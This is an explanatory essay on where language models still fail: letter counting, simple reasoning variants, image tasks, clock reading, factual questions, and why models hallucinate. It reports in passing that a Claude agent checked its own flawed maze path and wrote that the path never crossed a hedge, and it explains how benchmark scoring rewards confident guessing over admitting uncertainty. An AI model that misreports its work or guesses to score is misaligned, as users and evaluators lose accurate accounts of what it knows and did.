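Letter counting is the best-known example of the problem. Language models used to give confident wrong answers when users asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Models receive text as tokens, which are often longer than one letter, and different models split the same text differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that Claude splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini and Grok split it into five. In the test inputs of *SyntaxBench*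 (2026), tokens averaged 3.2 characters in English text and 1.9 in random strings.

Tokens hide the letters without destroying the information. If a model receives "straw" and "berry", it can still work out the answer:

r's in "strawberry" = r's in "straw" + r's in "berry" = 1 + 2 = 3

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves the general version of this sum and notes that a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token in its vocabulary. The model would then have to retrieve the right counts and add them correctly.

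Other evidence suggests that tokens are only part of the explanation. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) examined letter puzzles with 2,007 target words and found that the number of letters in a word mattered more than the number of tokens. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model was 7 to 24 percentage points more accurate at counting lists of random strings than lists whose items needed about a quarter as many tokens. Random strings are easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

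A second difficulty is that an exact procedure fails if any step goes wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a count of 100 items is free of errors only 37% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models seem to make slips of this kind in multiplication. For the largest model, 90% of the errors were off by a multiple of ten up to 100, compared with 58% for the smallest. An example of such an error would be answering 1006 for 34 × 29, which is 986. The last digit is right, but the answer is off by 20. This pattern suggests that the larger model carries out something like long multiplication and makes a slip along the way, whereas small models rely more on memorised products. However, slips are a poor explanation for 11000, which has only five digits.

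Models can also give a familiar answer instead of the correct count. In one test in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, a Qwen model given lists of 11 items answered "12" in 85% of cases. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small Gemma and Qwen models asked to count a letter overwhelmingly gave the same answer, usually "1", however often the letter occurred. The correct count was present in the models' early layers, but later layers suppressed it.

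The same competition occurs when models close brackets. *Failure by Interference* (2025) asked models to finish lines of program code that needed between one and four closing brackets. The models' tokenizers encode each sequence of closing brackets as a single token, so a model has to choose the whole sequence at once. Every model was perfect with one or two brackets, but most did badly with three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right. The paper attributes such errors to faulty mechanisms inside the model that outweigh sound ones. The models tested were mostly older and smaller, so this is only a plausible explanation of GPT-5.2's bracket error.

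A model may correctly count the r's in "strawberry" without being able to count letters in general. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 leading models answered this well-known question correctly when asked directly, but slight changes, such as adding an extra r to the word, still caused errors. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the original question. The failures it reports were selected from a few attempts to trip the models up.

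### Elementary tests without the faulty questions

Vendrow and colleagues measured how often the models of early 2025 got ordinary easy questions wrong, which hand-picked failures don't show. They used cleaned tests, which they call platinum benchmarks because a score of 100% should be possible on them.

When cleaning one reading test, the researchers discarded 86 of 250 questions, including "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" They discarded 352 of 600 from a test about photographs. They then counted the errors that remained.

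| Model | School word problems (274) | High-school maths (268) | Reading, SQuAD2.0 (164) | Pronoun puzzles (195) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high reasoning effort | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 3 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 4 | 22 | 9 | 10 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 1 | 2 | 35 | 14 |

The best model, o1, made 13 errors on 2,752 text questions, or about 0.5%. None of the 24 models was perfect overall, although many made no mistakes on the simplest arithmetic. Reasoning models made almost no errors in high-school mathematics, but o3-mini got more than a fifth of the reading questions wrong. Some of those questions can't be answered from the passage, and the correct response is to say so.

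Some errors followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Such a model could have an excellent average score and still be nearly useless for putting events in order.

Stronger models in the study generally made fewer mistakes, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably have lower failure rates on the same questions. Some of those questions may now be in their training data.

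### Alice's brothers and sisters

A fixed test contains only one version of each question, so it can miss errors that appear when the details change. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a template in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. If all the children have the same parents, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

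The researchers made four variations by changing N and M, using numbers no larger than seven, and ran each at least 30 times with each model and type of prompt. Although all four require the same reasoning, GPT-4's success rate was close to zero on one and close to 100% on another. Telling the model to think carefully did not remove these differences.

The researchers kept the same opening and changed the final question to find out whether the models were struggling with the arithmetic or the family relations. The last column shows the answers for an invented family in which Alice has four brothers and two sisters.

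| Final question | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | M + 1 | 3 |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | 4 |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | 6 |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | 3 |

Models solved the last three questions without such swings, including the one in the final row, which requires the same sum as the first. They could add one to M and identify Alice as a girl, but did not reliably count her among her brother's sisters.

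Reasoning models did much better on average, but o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also showed large swings on versions of the problem. All three date from early 2025 or before, so the study provides little evidence about current systems, even though it was published in January 2026. Its method is still useful because an average over the four variations would have hidden the pattern. A user whose family matched a variation the model failed would have got a wrong answer almost every time they asked.

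### How far 2026 models can count

The closest comparable test of 2026 models is even simpler. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. They switched tools off and tried every length in ascending order. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not.

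The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. When models were grouped by release year, the median rose only 1.6-fold, while the amount of text they can take in grew about 80-fold. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to the limit and then collapsed over a narrow range.

Capacity is a less strict measure than the zero-error horizon. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was an isolated error at a length the model could usually handle, so the zero-error horizon would be shorter than the capacity.

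As with Alice's family, superficial changes affected the results. One frontier model counted up to 89 when commas separated the items but only up to 19 when the separator was a section sign (§). The errors also followed a pattern. Of the 47 errors Gemini 3.7 Flash made beyond its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low, as if it had kept track of the units and tens but lost a hundred.

Whether these errors are silly depends on the length of the input. A failure at 20 items is harder to excuse than one at 400, where a person counting identical letters by eye could easily lose their place. Dai and Fan write that a person with a pencil has no limit, but they did not test people.

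### Writing out the steps

Written reasoning should help most with a task like parity. The model can go through the digits one at a time and note after each whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. For 11000 the notes would read odd, even, even, even, even. Each step depends only on the previous note and the next digit, so the model doesn't have to produce the answer in one go.

Dai and Fan's results support this for tasks where a model can write down the intermediate result and find it again. When models had to track objects through a series of swaps, turning reasoning on increased the length they could handle in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6.

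Reasoning did not help with counting identical items. Across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, even though the median model produced 224 times as much text with reasoning on. Dai and Fan's explanation is that a note such as "57 so far" does not help if nothing marks which "a" was the 57th. Individual models varied widely. Among six open models studied more closely, reasoning more than doubled one model's capacity. It cut another's by 40%, because that model kept recounting in groups until it ran out of space.

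### Running code

A short program solves all of these counting tasks exactly. In Python, `"strawberry".count("r")` gives 3, and `"11000".count("1") % 2` gives 0, meaning the number of 1s is even. Once the program is running, tokens and familiar answers can't affect the count.

The model still has to choose to write a program, and it may not do so when a question looks trivial. In an example from OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.2, the model uses code to calculate the area of a circle whose radius is the number of r's in "blueberry", but the prompt tells it to. The guide's sample rules for when to prefer tools cover recent or user-specific data and particular documents, but not counting. Developers can require the model to call a tool, which makes sense for software that only checks invoices but would slow down a general assistant.

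The model also has to give the program the right input. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of identical items into a tool call. Both copied it perfectly up to a few hundred items but made errors on longer rows, so even a correct program would have given the wrong count. For long inputs, the program needs to read the original text rather than the model's copy.

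## Reading clocks, tracing paths and counting shapes in images

Many language models are multimodal, meaning they accept images as well as text, and they can do very well on difficult questions about images. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.2% on a set of college-level questions with diagrams, charts and tables, within half a point of the best human expert. But the same model answered only 5 of 85 questions correctly on ActiveVision, a test from July 2026 on which three people averaged 96.1%.

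### Seventeen tasks that take more than a glance

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, describe how they built ActiveVision from 17 tasks in three families. One task from each family gives an idea of the test:

- Scanning: count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph.
- Following a path: start at the marked end of a tangled rope, follow it through every crossing, and list the labelled points along the way.
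- Comparing shapes: count the fabric patches on a cloth whose outline matches a paper template.

For each task, a program generates a random layout with a known answer, and an image generator redraws it as a realistic photograph. The test uses five images per task, or 85 in all. Answers have to match exactly, so counting 11 patches instead of 12 is an error. The three people worked without help, took about 34 seconds per question, and scored between 94.1% and 97.6%.

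The models first answered without tools, at their highest reasoning settings. Three of them then worked as agents that could write and run image-processing code.

| | Correct without tools | Correct with code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.2% | not tested |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| People | 96.1% | not applicable |

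GPT-5.5 scored highest without tools but got no right answers on 11 of the 17 tasks. More reasoning barely helped. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting made each question nearly a hundred times as expensive and increased the number of correct answers from 2 to 9. For Claude Fable 5, more reasoning cost 31 times as much and did not improve accuracy. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 did no better than when the researchers sent it the question without the image.

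### One encoding of the picture

The proposed explanation is that a model without tools can't look at a picture again after encoding it. An encoder turns the picture once into a fixed sequence of visual tokens, which the model processes along with the text. A person following the rope moves their eyes along it and goes back after losing their place, which vision researchers call active observation. The model has to work with what the encoding kept and what it has written about the image since.

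A written description is a poor substitute for the picture in these tasks. Twenty dots have 190 pairwise spatial relations, and a description such as "about twenty dots, mostly on the left" preserves hardly any of them. Zhang and colleagues also gave the patches random outlines that have no names, so that a model could not describe them as "three triangles and a star".

This would explain why reasoning helps so little. As with rows of identical letters, a running total is no use if the model can't distinguish the patches it has already counted from the rest.

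However, the scores do not show where the information gets lost. The encoder may discard details that the task requires, or the model may fail to use details that remain in the visual tokens. Encoding an image only once doesn't rule out active observation, because a model can shift its attention among the visual tokens as it reasons. Zhang and colleagues therefore study how the models behave, and their results show that the models act as if they had looked at the image only once.

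### Three typical failures

On scanning tasks, models typically fail by stopping early, for example after counting five or six of ten items. They may also merge neighbouring items or mistake the background for an item. Across eight counting tasks, the models tended to count too few, and they missed a larger share of the items when there were more to count.

On path tasks, a model may guess where a path ends from how it begins, without following the steps between. Three of the tasks ask for an ordered list of what a path passes. Zhang and colleagues pooled 18 runs of the test, covering five models at various reasoning settings, for a total of 270 attempts at these lists. None was completely right, and most went wrong within the first two steps. These early errors rule out the idea that the models follow a path well and slowly drift off it. They are weaker evidence that the models guess the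 end, because a model that tried to follow the path and lost it at the first crossing would produce similar lists.

On comparison tasks, a model may report what is usual instead of what the image shows. Two panels that look nearly the same usually are the same, and the models mostly answered that they were. On two tasks that ask which parts of a pair of panels differ, GPT-5.5 with reasoning off missed 73% of the real differences and wrongly flagged 21% of the identical parts. More reasoning moved it towards the safe answer that nothing differs. At its three highest reasoning settings it flagged nothing, so it missed every real difference.

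### Why code only partly helps

Unlike a program that counts the letters in a word, one that works on a photograph first has to find the things to count.

The agents did best on comparing shapes, where they could crop out a template and measure it against the candidates. They solved 43% to 66% of those questions. On the 25 path questions, Claude Fable 5 solved 10, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 3 and GPT-5.5 solved 1. All three failed every question that asked them to count separate loops in a tangle.

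In one example, GPT-5.5 had to count the areas enclosed by a network of strands and beads lying on cobblestones. For a connected network drawn without crossings, Euler's formula gives the number:

enclosed areas = strands − beads + 1

The network had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the correct answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. The agent applied the same formula correctly, but its code confused the strands with the cracks between the stones and counted 67 strands and 56 beads, which gave 67 − 56 + 1 = 12.

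The agents also failed to notice such mistakes. In a picture of a hedge maze, a Claude agent's program mistook a shadowed piece of hedge for a corridor and drew a path through it. The agent inspected the drawing, wrote that the path never crossed a hedge, and submitted it. An agent that uses code can rely somewhat less on seeing the picture and more on checking the program's result, but it still has to see the picture to do that check.

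Each question took an agent 12 to 15 minutes and cost between $2.74 and $7.63. Besides using code, the agents could look at the image again, at least in a limited way, since about half of their tool calls dealt with images, including enlarged crops of the original. The best of them still failed about half the questions.

### What 85 images can show

The sample is large enough to establish the gap between models and people but too small to rank the models. The 95% interval runs from about 6% to 19% for GPT-5.5's score and from about 1% to 10% for Claude Fable 5's, so the two overlap. Results for single tasks are even less certain, since a model that fails all five images of a task could have a true success rate of up to 45% on it.

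The human baseline included only three people, but they agreed closely. Their high scores suggest that the image generator rarely made the answer key wrong when it redrew the layouts.

Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that should take more than a single look to solve, and they used realistic-looking synthetic images. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often models misread a receipt or describe a holiday photograph wrongly. The test supports the narrower conclusion that the leading models of mid-2026 mostly failed when a task required exact scanning, tracing or comparison across a crowded image. It does not cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

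### ClockBench

Reading a clock is a more familiar task, and models have improved at it quickly. In an early study, *Lost in Time* (2025), Saxena and colleagues tested seven models on 62 clock images. The best model read only 22.6% of them exactly.

Alek Safar created ClockBench later that year. He drew 180 new clocks so that no model could have seen them in training, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The clocks have 36 face designs, with Roman or Arabic numerals, unusual orientations, mirrored layouts and colourful backgrounds. Thirty-seven show times that the model has to recognise as impossible.

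ClockBench has four questions about each clock, or 720 in all. According to the project's page, *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model has to read the time, add or subtract an interval, work out the result of turning one hand by a given angle, and convert the time to another time zone. Five people provided the human baseline.

In the first round, people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly and the best of 11 models read 13.3%. Grok 4 labeled 63.3% of the clocks impossible, about three times the true share. By March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.4, had reached 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people, according to the highlights of Stanford HAI's report. Elsewhere the report gives these figures as 50.6% and 90.7%, respectively.

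The gap had therefore shrunk from about 76 percentage points to about 40. But when the models misread a clock, their median errors ranged from about one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people. A person could be off by three minutes after a careless glance, but a model that is off by two hours has misjudged or confused the hands.

Claude Opus 4.6 read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly, though it answered the car wash question, another easy task, correctly in all ten runs. Reasoning did not reliably help either. On an older ClockBench leaderboard, Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% without extended reasoning and 14.4% in its "Thinking" version, while GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. These versions may differ in other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause of the lower scores.

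### Newer models and clocks

The March scores predate GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, so they don't show whether the best models of October 2026 still do worse than people.

*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) gives indirect evidence about two models from the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues trained an image generator to draw clocks at a requested time. They checked the drawings with the two models, which they had picked for their ClockBench results, and with a specialist program that only reads clocks. The table shows how often the readings from each of the three matched the requested time.

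| Reader | Quarter-hours, such as 7:15 | Times between five-minute marks, such as 7:18 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| Specialist program | 77.7% | 77.6% |

Some mismatches may have occurred because the generator drew the wrong time. But the specialist program did equally well on both sets, so the drop for the two language models probably comes from misreading the clocks. A match required both hands to be within 6 degrees, which is one minute for the minute hand. People might miss that on an odd time too, but the researchers did not ask people to read the second set. These results suggest that clock reading was still imperfect in the summer of 2026, but they can't replace a ClockBench score.

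### Why models misread clocks

To read a clock, a model has to tell the hands apart, judge where each one points, and combine the two directions into a time. An error at any step can make the answer wrong. For example, if a model swaps the hands at three o'clock, it will read a time near a quarter past twelve.

Models may misread clocks because their training images show too few different times, an explanation that Fu, González and colleagues (2025) consider probable in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*. Image generators make errors that fit this explanation. When Güzelant and colleagues asked four of them for clocks at specified times, fewer than 1% of the pictures had both hands in the right place. The generators often drew 10:10 instead, the time usually shown in advertisements. Google's Nano Banana did so in 47% of its readable clocks.

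Training on more images may not be enough to teach a model to read clocks in general. Fu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1, which means training it further on a narrow task. According to Stanford HAI, training on 5,000 synthetic clocks improved results on familiar styles but not on real photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the hands, it also became worse at judging their direction. Stanford HAI concludes that combining several visual cues is a bigger problem than the training data.

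*State Beyond Appearance* (2026) offers some evidence that the problem can be reduced. On its set of controlled clock images, Gemini 3.1 Pro was within one minute of the right time in 22.0% of cases, with an average error of about an hour. A small Qwen model was that accurate in 16.8% of cases, and in 67.2% after the researchers applied their own method for improving it. Fu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that this gain would extend to unfamiliar clocks.

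### Work that needs the same skills

Zhang and colleagues liken finding differences between two curves to comparing ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity, and following a rope to inspecting wiring. They also mention floor plans, microscope slides and changes between satellite images, but they tested no model on any of these jobs. IEEE Spectrum reports similar warnings from researchers about medical images and driving. Judging driverless cars and other systems that act on camera images requires separate evidence.

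If the analogy with ECGs holds, the models' bias towards "no difference" would be the most worrying of the three failures. A missed change would produce the same report as a healthy patient's unchanged trace, so a doctor would have to compare the two recordings to catch the error.

Trained people also miss things. Zhang and colleagues cite a chest X-ray study in which readers never looked directly at about 30% of the nodules they missed.

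## Confident wrong answers to questions of fact

A wrong answer about benefit rates or election rules is harder to spot than a miscounted row of letters, because people who ask a chatbot such questions usually don't know the answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions of this kind to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. It published the results that October in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of a planned series. TRT Haber's Turkish-language report on the test, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok.

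The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact's team marked the answers by hand on five criteria:

- Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and the answer represents the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources, separates fact from opinion and admits uncertainty.
- Timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date.
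- Consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same from day to day and across different wordings.
- Civic responsibility: whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

An answer can give a real figure that is out of date. When Full Fact asked how much money asylum seekers receive, Gemini and Claude sometimes presented a weekly rate of £8.86 as current, but a rate of £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025.

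Full Fact calls the overall results mixed. The chatbots answered many questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive topics. A common weakness was to present a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations.

The daily repetition also showed that some answers changed from day to day. Asked what year England last won a major football tournament, several models gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. England's women won the European Championship in both years, so 2022 was correct until the 2025 win. A user who asks only once cannot notice the variation.

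If every chatbot answered every question each day, the test produced about 7,700 answers. That is plenty for measuring consistency, but they all answer the same 22 questions, which fact checkers chose. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often chatbots are wrong across everything people ask.

### An extra day and a former prime minister

One question asked how many migrants had arrived in the UK by small boat in the first half of 2026. Most models gave correct figures, but on 4 August Gemini answered 12,210. The fact checkers worked out where the number came from:

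14,526 (arrivals from 1 January to 1 August) − 2,316 (arrivals in July) = 12,210

The subtraction is correct, so a reader who checked it on a calculator would not have found the error. The first number includes arrivals on 1 August, so the result covers January to June plus one day in August. Gemini should have subtracted that day too, or quoted the official figure for the half-year.

In the other, simpler error, DeepSeek reported on 15 September that Sir Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. The likely cause is that a model's training text stops at some date, and the model has no newer information unless the surrounding software supplies it.

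Most British adults can easily name the prime minister, so getting it wrong is a silly error in the strict sense. The small-boat error is more like a slip a hurried researcher might make. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, says the main problem is that the systems answer in the same confident tone whether the answer is correct, out of date or about something that has not happened yet.

### News answers

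*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an earlier study, covered far more questions. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC.

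The error rate in the report by the EBU and BBC depends on which problems are counted. At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers. This figure includes poor sourcing, missing context and opinion presented as fact, though it is often read as the share of false answers. About a fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information, according to an EBU summary that the trade fair organiser Spielwarenmesse reprinted. When minor problems are included, 81% of the answers had some issue, according to the security association ASIS International.

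Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) gives the results for each assistant.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini often gave no source or the wrong one, which greatly affected the headline figure. The other three assistants averaged 34%. But some answers were clearly wrong in substance. Perplexity, for example, claimed that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law does not regulate it.

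In an earlier, smaller study from February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues. The comparable figure in the later study was 37%. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but the published figures describe the assistants as they were in mid-2025, a year before Full Fact began its test.

In a newer test, Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It announced the results in May 2026. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The share for Grok was almost 52%. Forum AI also says that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, which is again a much broader category than factual error.

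Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with input from experts in geopolitics and foreign affairs. The reliability of the 36% figure depends on how often that model agrees with human graders. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data.

### Questions about money

In July, an experienced paraplanner (a specialist who prepares analyses for financial advisers) asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, for Saturn's September report on financial advice, *Artificial Authority* (2026). The 17 models still in service failed in 57% of cases, according to Randall (2026) in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*.

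| | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|
| All questions | 57% |
| Easy questions, no calculation | 46% |
| Hard questions, several tax rules | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | 39% |

To pass, an answer had to contain every figure, rule, warning and deadline that a qualified adviser would consider essential. A standard this strict produces high failure rates even when most of each answer is right. If a question has eight essential points and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one, independently of the others, it passes only 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power).

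Incompleteness accounted for more than half of the failures. Leaving out a required figure, limit or deadline made up 18.4%, and other kinds of incompleteness made up 37.1%. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of the failures, or about 3.5% of all answers if each failed answer counts once.

Omissions can still be serious. Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks* describes an answer that recommended paying off the debts with the highest interest rates first, without mentioning that unpaid rent or council tax can have far worse consequences in the UK than a credit card balance. Invented rules can also cost users money. Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* includes a false AI-generated claim that graduates can stop their student loan payments by moving abroad, when moving could raise the payments.

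Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers, who compete with free chatbots, so it benefits if the chatbots' failure rate is high. This is not evidence that the marking was wrong, but the choice of standard strongly affected the result.

### Why an average would mean nothing

The tests that produced the 45% and 57% error rates differ in every part of how they define an error rate, so the mean of the two, 51%, is not the error rate of any population of answers.

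| Test | Answers | Who marked them | When an answer fails | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, mid-2025 | More than 3,000 about news | Journalists | It has a significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Those about elections | The company's AI model | It contains a factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Saturn, July 2026 | More than 10,000 about money | A paraplanner | It lacks or misstates any essential point | 57% |

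A correct answer that credits the wrong newspaper could fail the first test and pass the second. An answer with no false statements could fail the third because it leaves out a deadline. The tests also use different models and different questions, and none of the questions come from a representative sample of what people ask.

In *Can AI answer your money questions?*, the British consumer organisation Which? put 15 common money questions to five free AI tools and gave each answer up to 20 points for accuracy. Scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. In Saturn's test, free models passed only 37% of the time. An answer that covers two-thirds of what it should would earn about 67% of the points from Which? but fail Saturn's test, so both results could be correct for the same answers.

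### Why models make things up

Some of the wrong answers look like guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to give more useful answers. The first part concerns base models and holds even if every statement in the training text is true.

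The argument links writing true statements to recognising them. Take a stack of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them plausible false ones picked at random. A judge has to sort the true from the false. Any language model can serve as this judge if it accepts each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

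share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of the stack misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of plausible true statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total the training text gives them.

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both lead to false output:

- Suppose it accepts 10% of the false statements. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they have more than 10% of the model's probability. More than 10% of what the model writes will then be false.
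- Suppose it rejects true statements that make up 10% of the training text. If δ is small, the model puts about 10% of its probability on rejected statements. True ones can take up only a little of this, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to false statements.

Mistakes on 10% of one half of the stack affect 5% of the whole stack, which explains the factor of 2.

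With birthdays, for example, each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364. A model that knows nothing about 1,000 people might give all 365 dates the same probability for each of them. As a judge, it rejects every statement, so it is wrong about the true half, and δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model would name a wrong date 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

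The result matters because pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down would bring the model closer to the training text, which is the goal of pretraining. A base model can therefore avoid false statements only if it can tell true from false. It often can't do this for facts like birthdays, because one person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling has patterns they can learn.

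### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, the singleton rate of the training text estimates how often a base model will be wrong. This rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose ten sentences in a text mention a birthday. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different person who appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

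A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of facts that appear only once in the training data to estimate the chance that the next example will be about something new. When many facts appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all, and the model can only guess at those. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had proved an earlier version of this result that did not include users' questions or the option of abstaining.

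The formal guarantee is weaker than the rule of thumb, because it subtracts a margin that depends on the number of training examples, N:

(35 + 6 ln N) / √N

With a million examples about birthdays, this margin is about 12 percentage points. If δ is zero, a singleton rate of 20% then guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, that minimum rises to about 18%.

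### Scoring that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers could train a model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a 10% chance, it averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining.

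A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs k points, and an abstention counts as zero. A model that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p)k points from answering. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the tester sets the penalty at

k = t / (1 − t)

The expected score is then positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. For a confidence of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The September 2025 version of the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

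| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

A model should answer a question when the expected score for answering is positive. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalized wrong answers.

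Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than it gave an answer rated fair that contained a false statement. They recommend stating the confidence target and the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of established tests. They doubt that separate hallucination tests are enough, because a model that abstains would still score lower on all the other tests.

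Chatbots seem to rarely decline to answer a question. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran more than 22,000 prompts about public services and compared the answers with official sources. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were correct but that the chatbots rarely said they didn't know. According to the Open Data Institute, one answer told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland when it was not. The models in this study, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, were older or smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

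### Objections to this account

The theorem applies to base models with small δ, but the chatbots people use have gone through post-training, which changes their probabilities. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards. The singleton rate therefore doesn't estimate how often a current chatbot is wrong. Kalai and colleagues reject the popular conclusion that hallucinations are inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered only the questions it covers and said "I don't know" to the rest, but it would be much less useful than a chatbot.

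The claim about tests is harder to assess. The algebra proves that guessing raises scores, but not that models guess because of test scores. The paper reports no experiment in which a developer changed the scoring and the model then made fewer false statements. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, and a sceptic could object that companies choose their own training rewards and could penalise wrong guesses without waiting for public benchmarks to change. The paper replies that a model trained this way would fall behind in the rankings. That explains why companies are reluctant to do it, but they are still responsible for the choice.

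Penalties also work only if the model is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, and even a well-calibrated model may not be.

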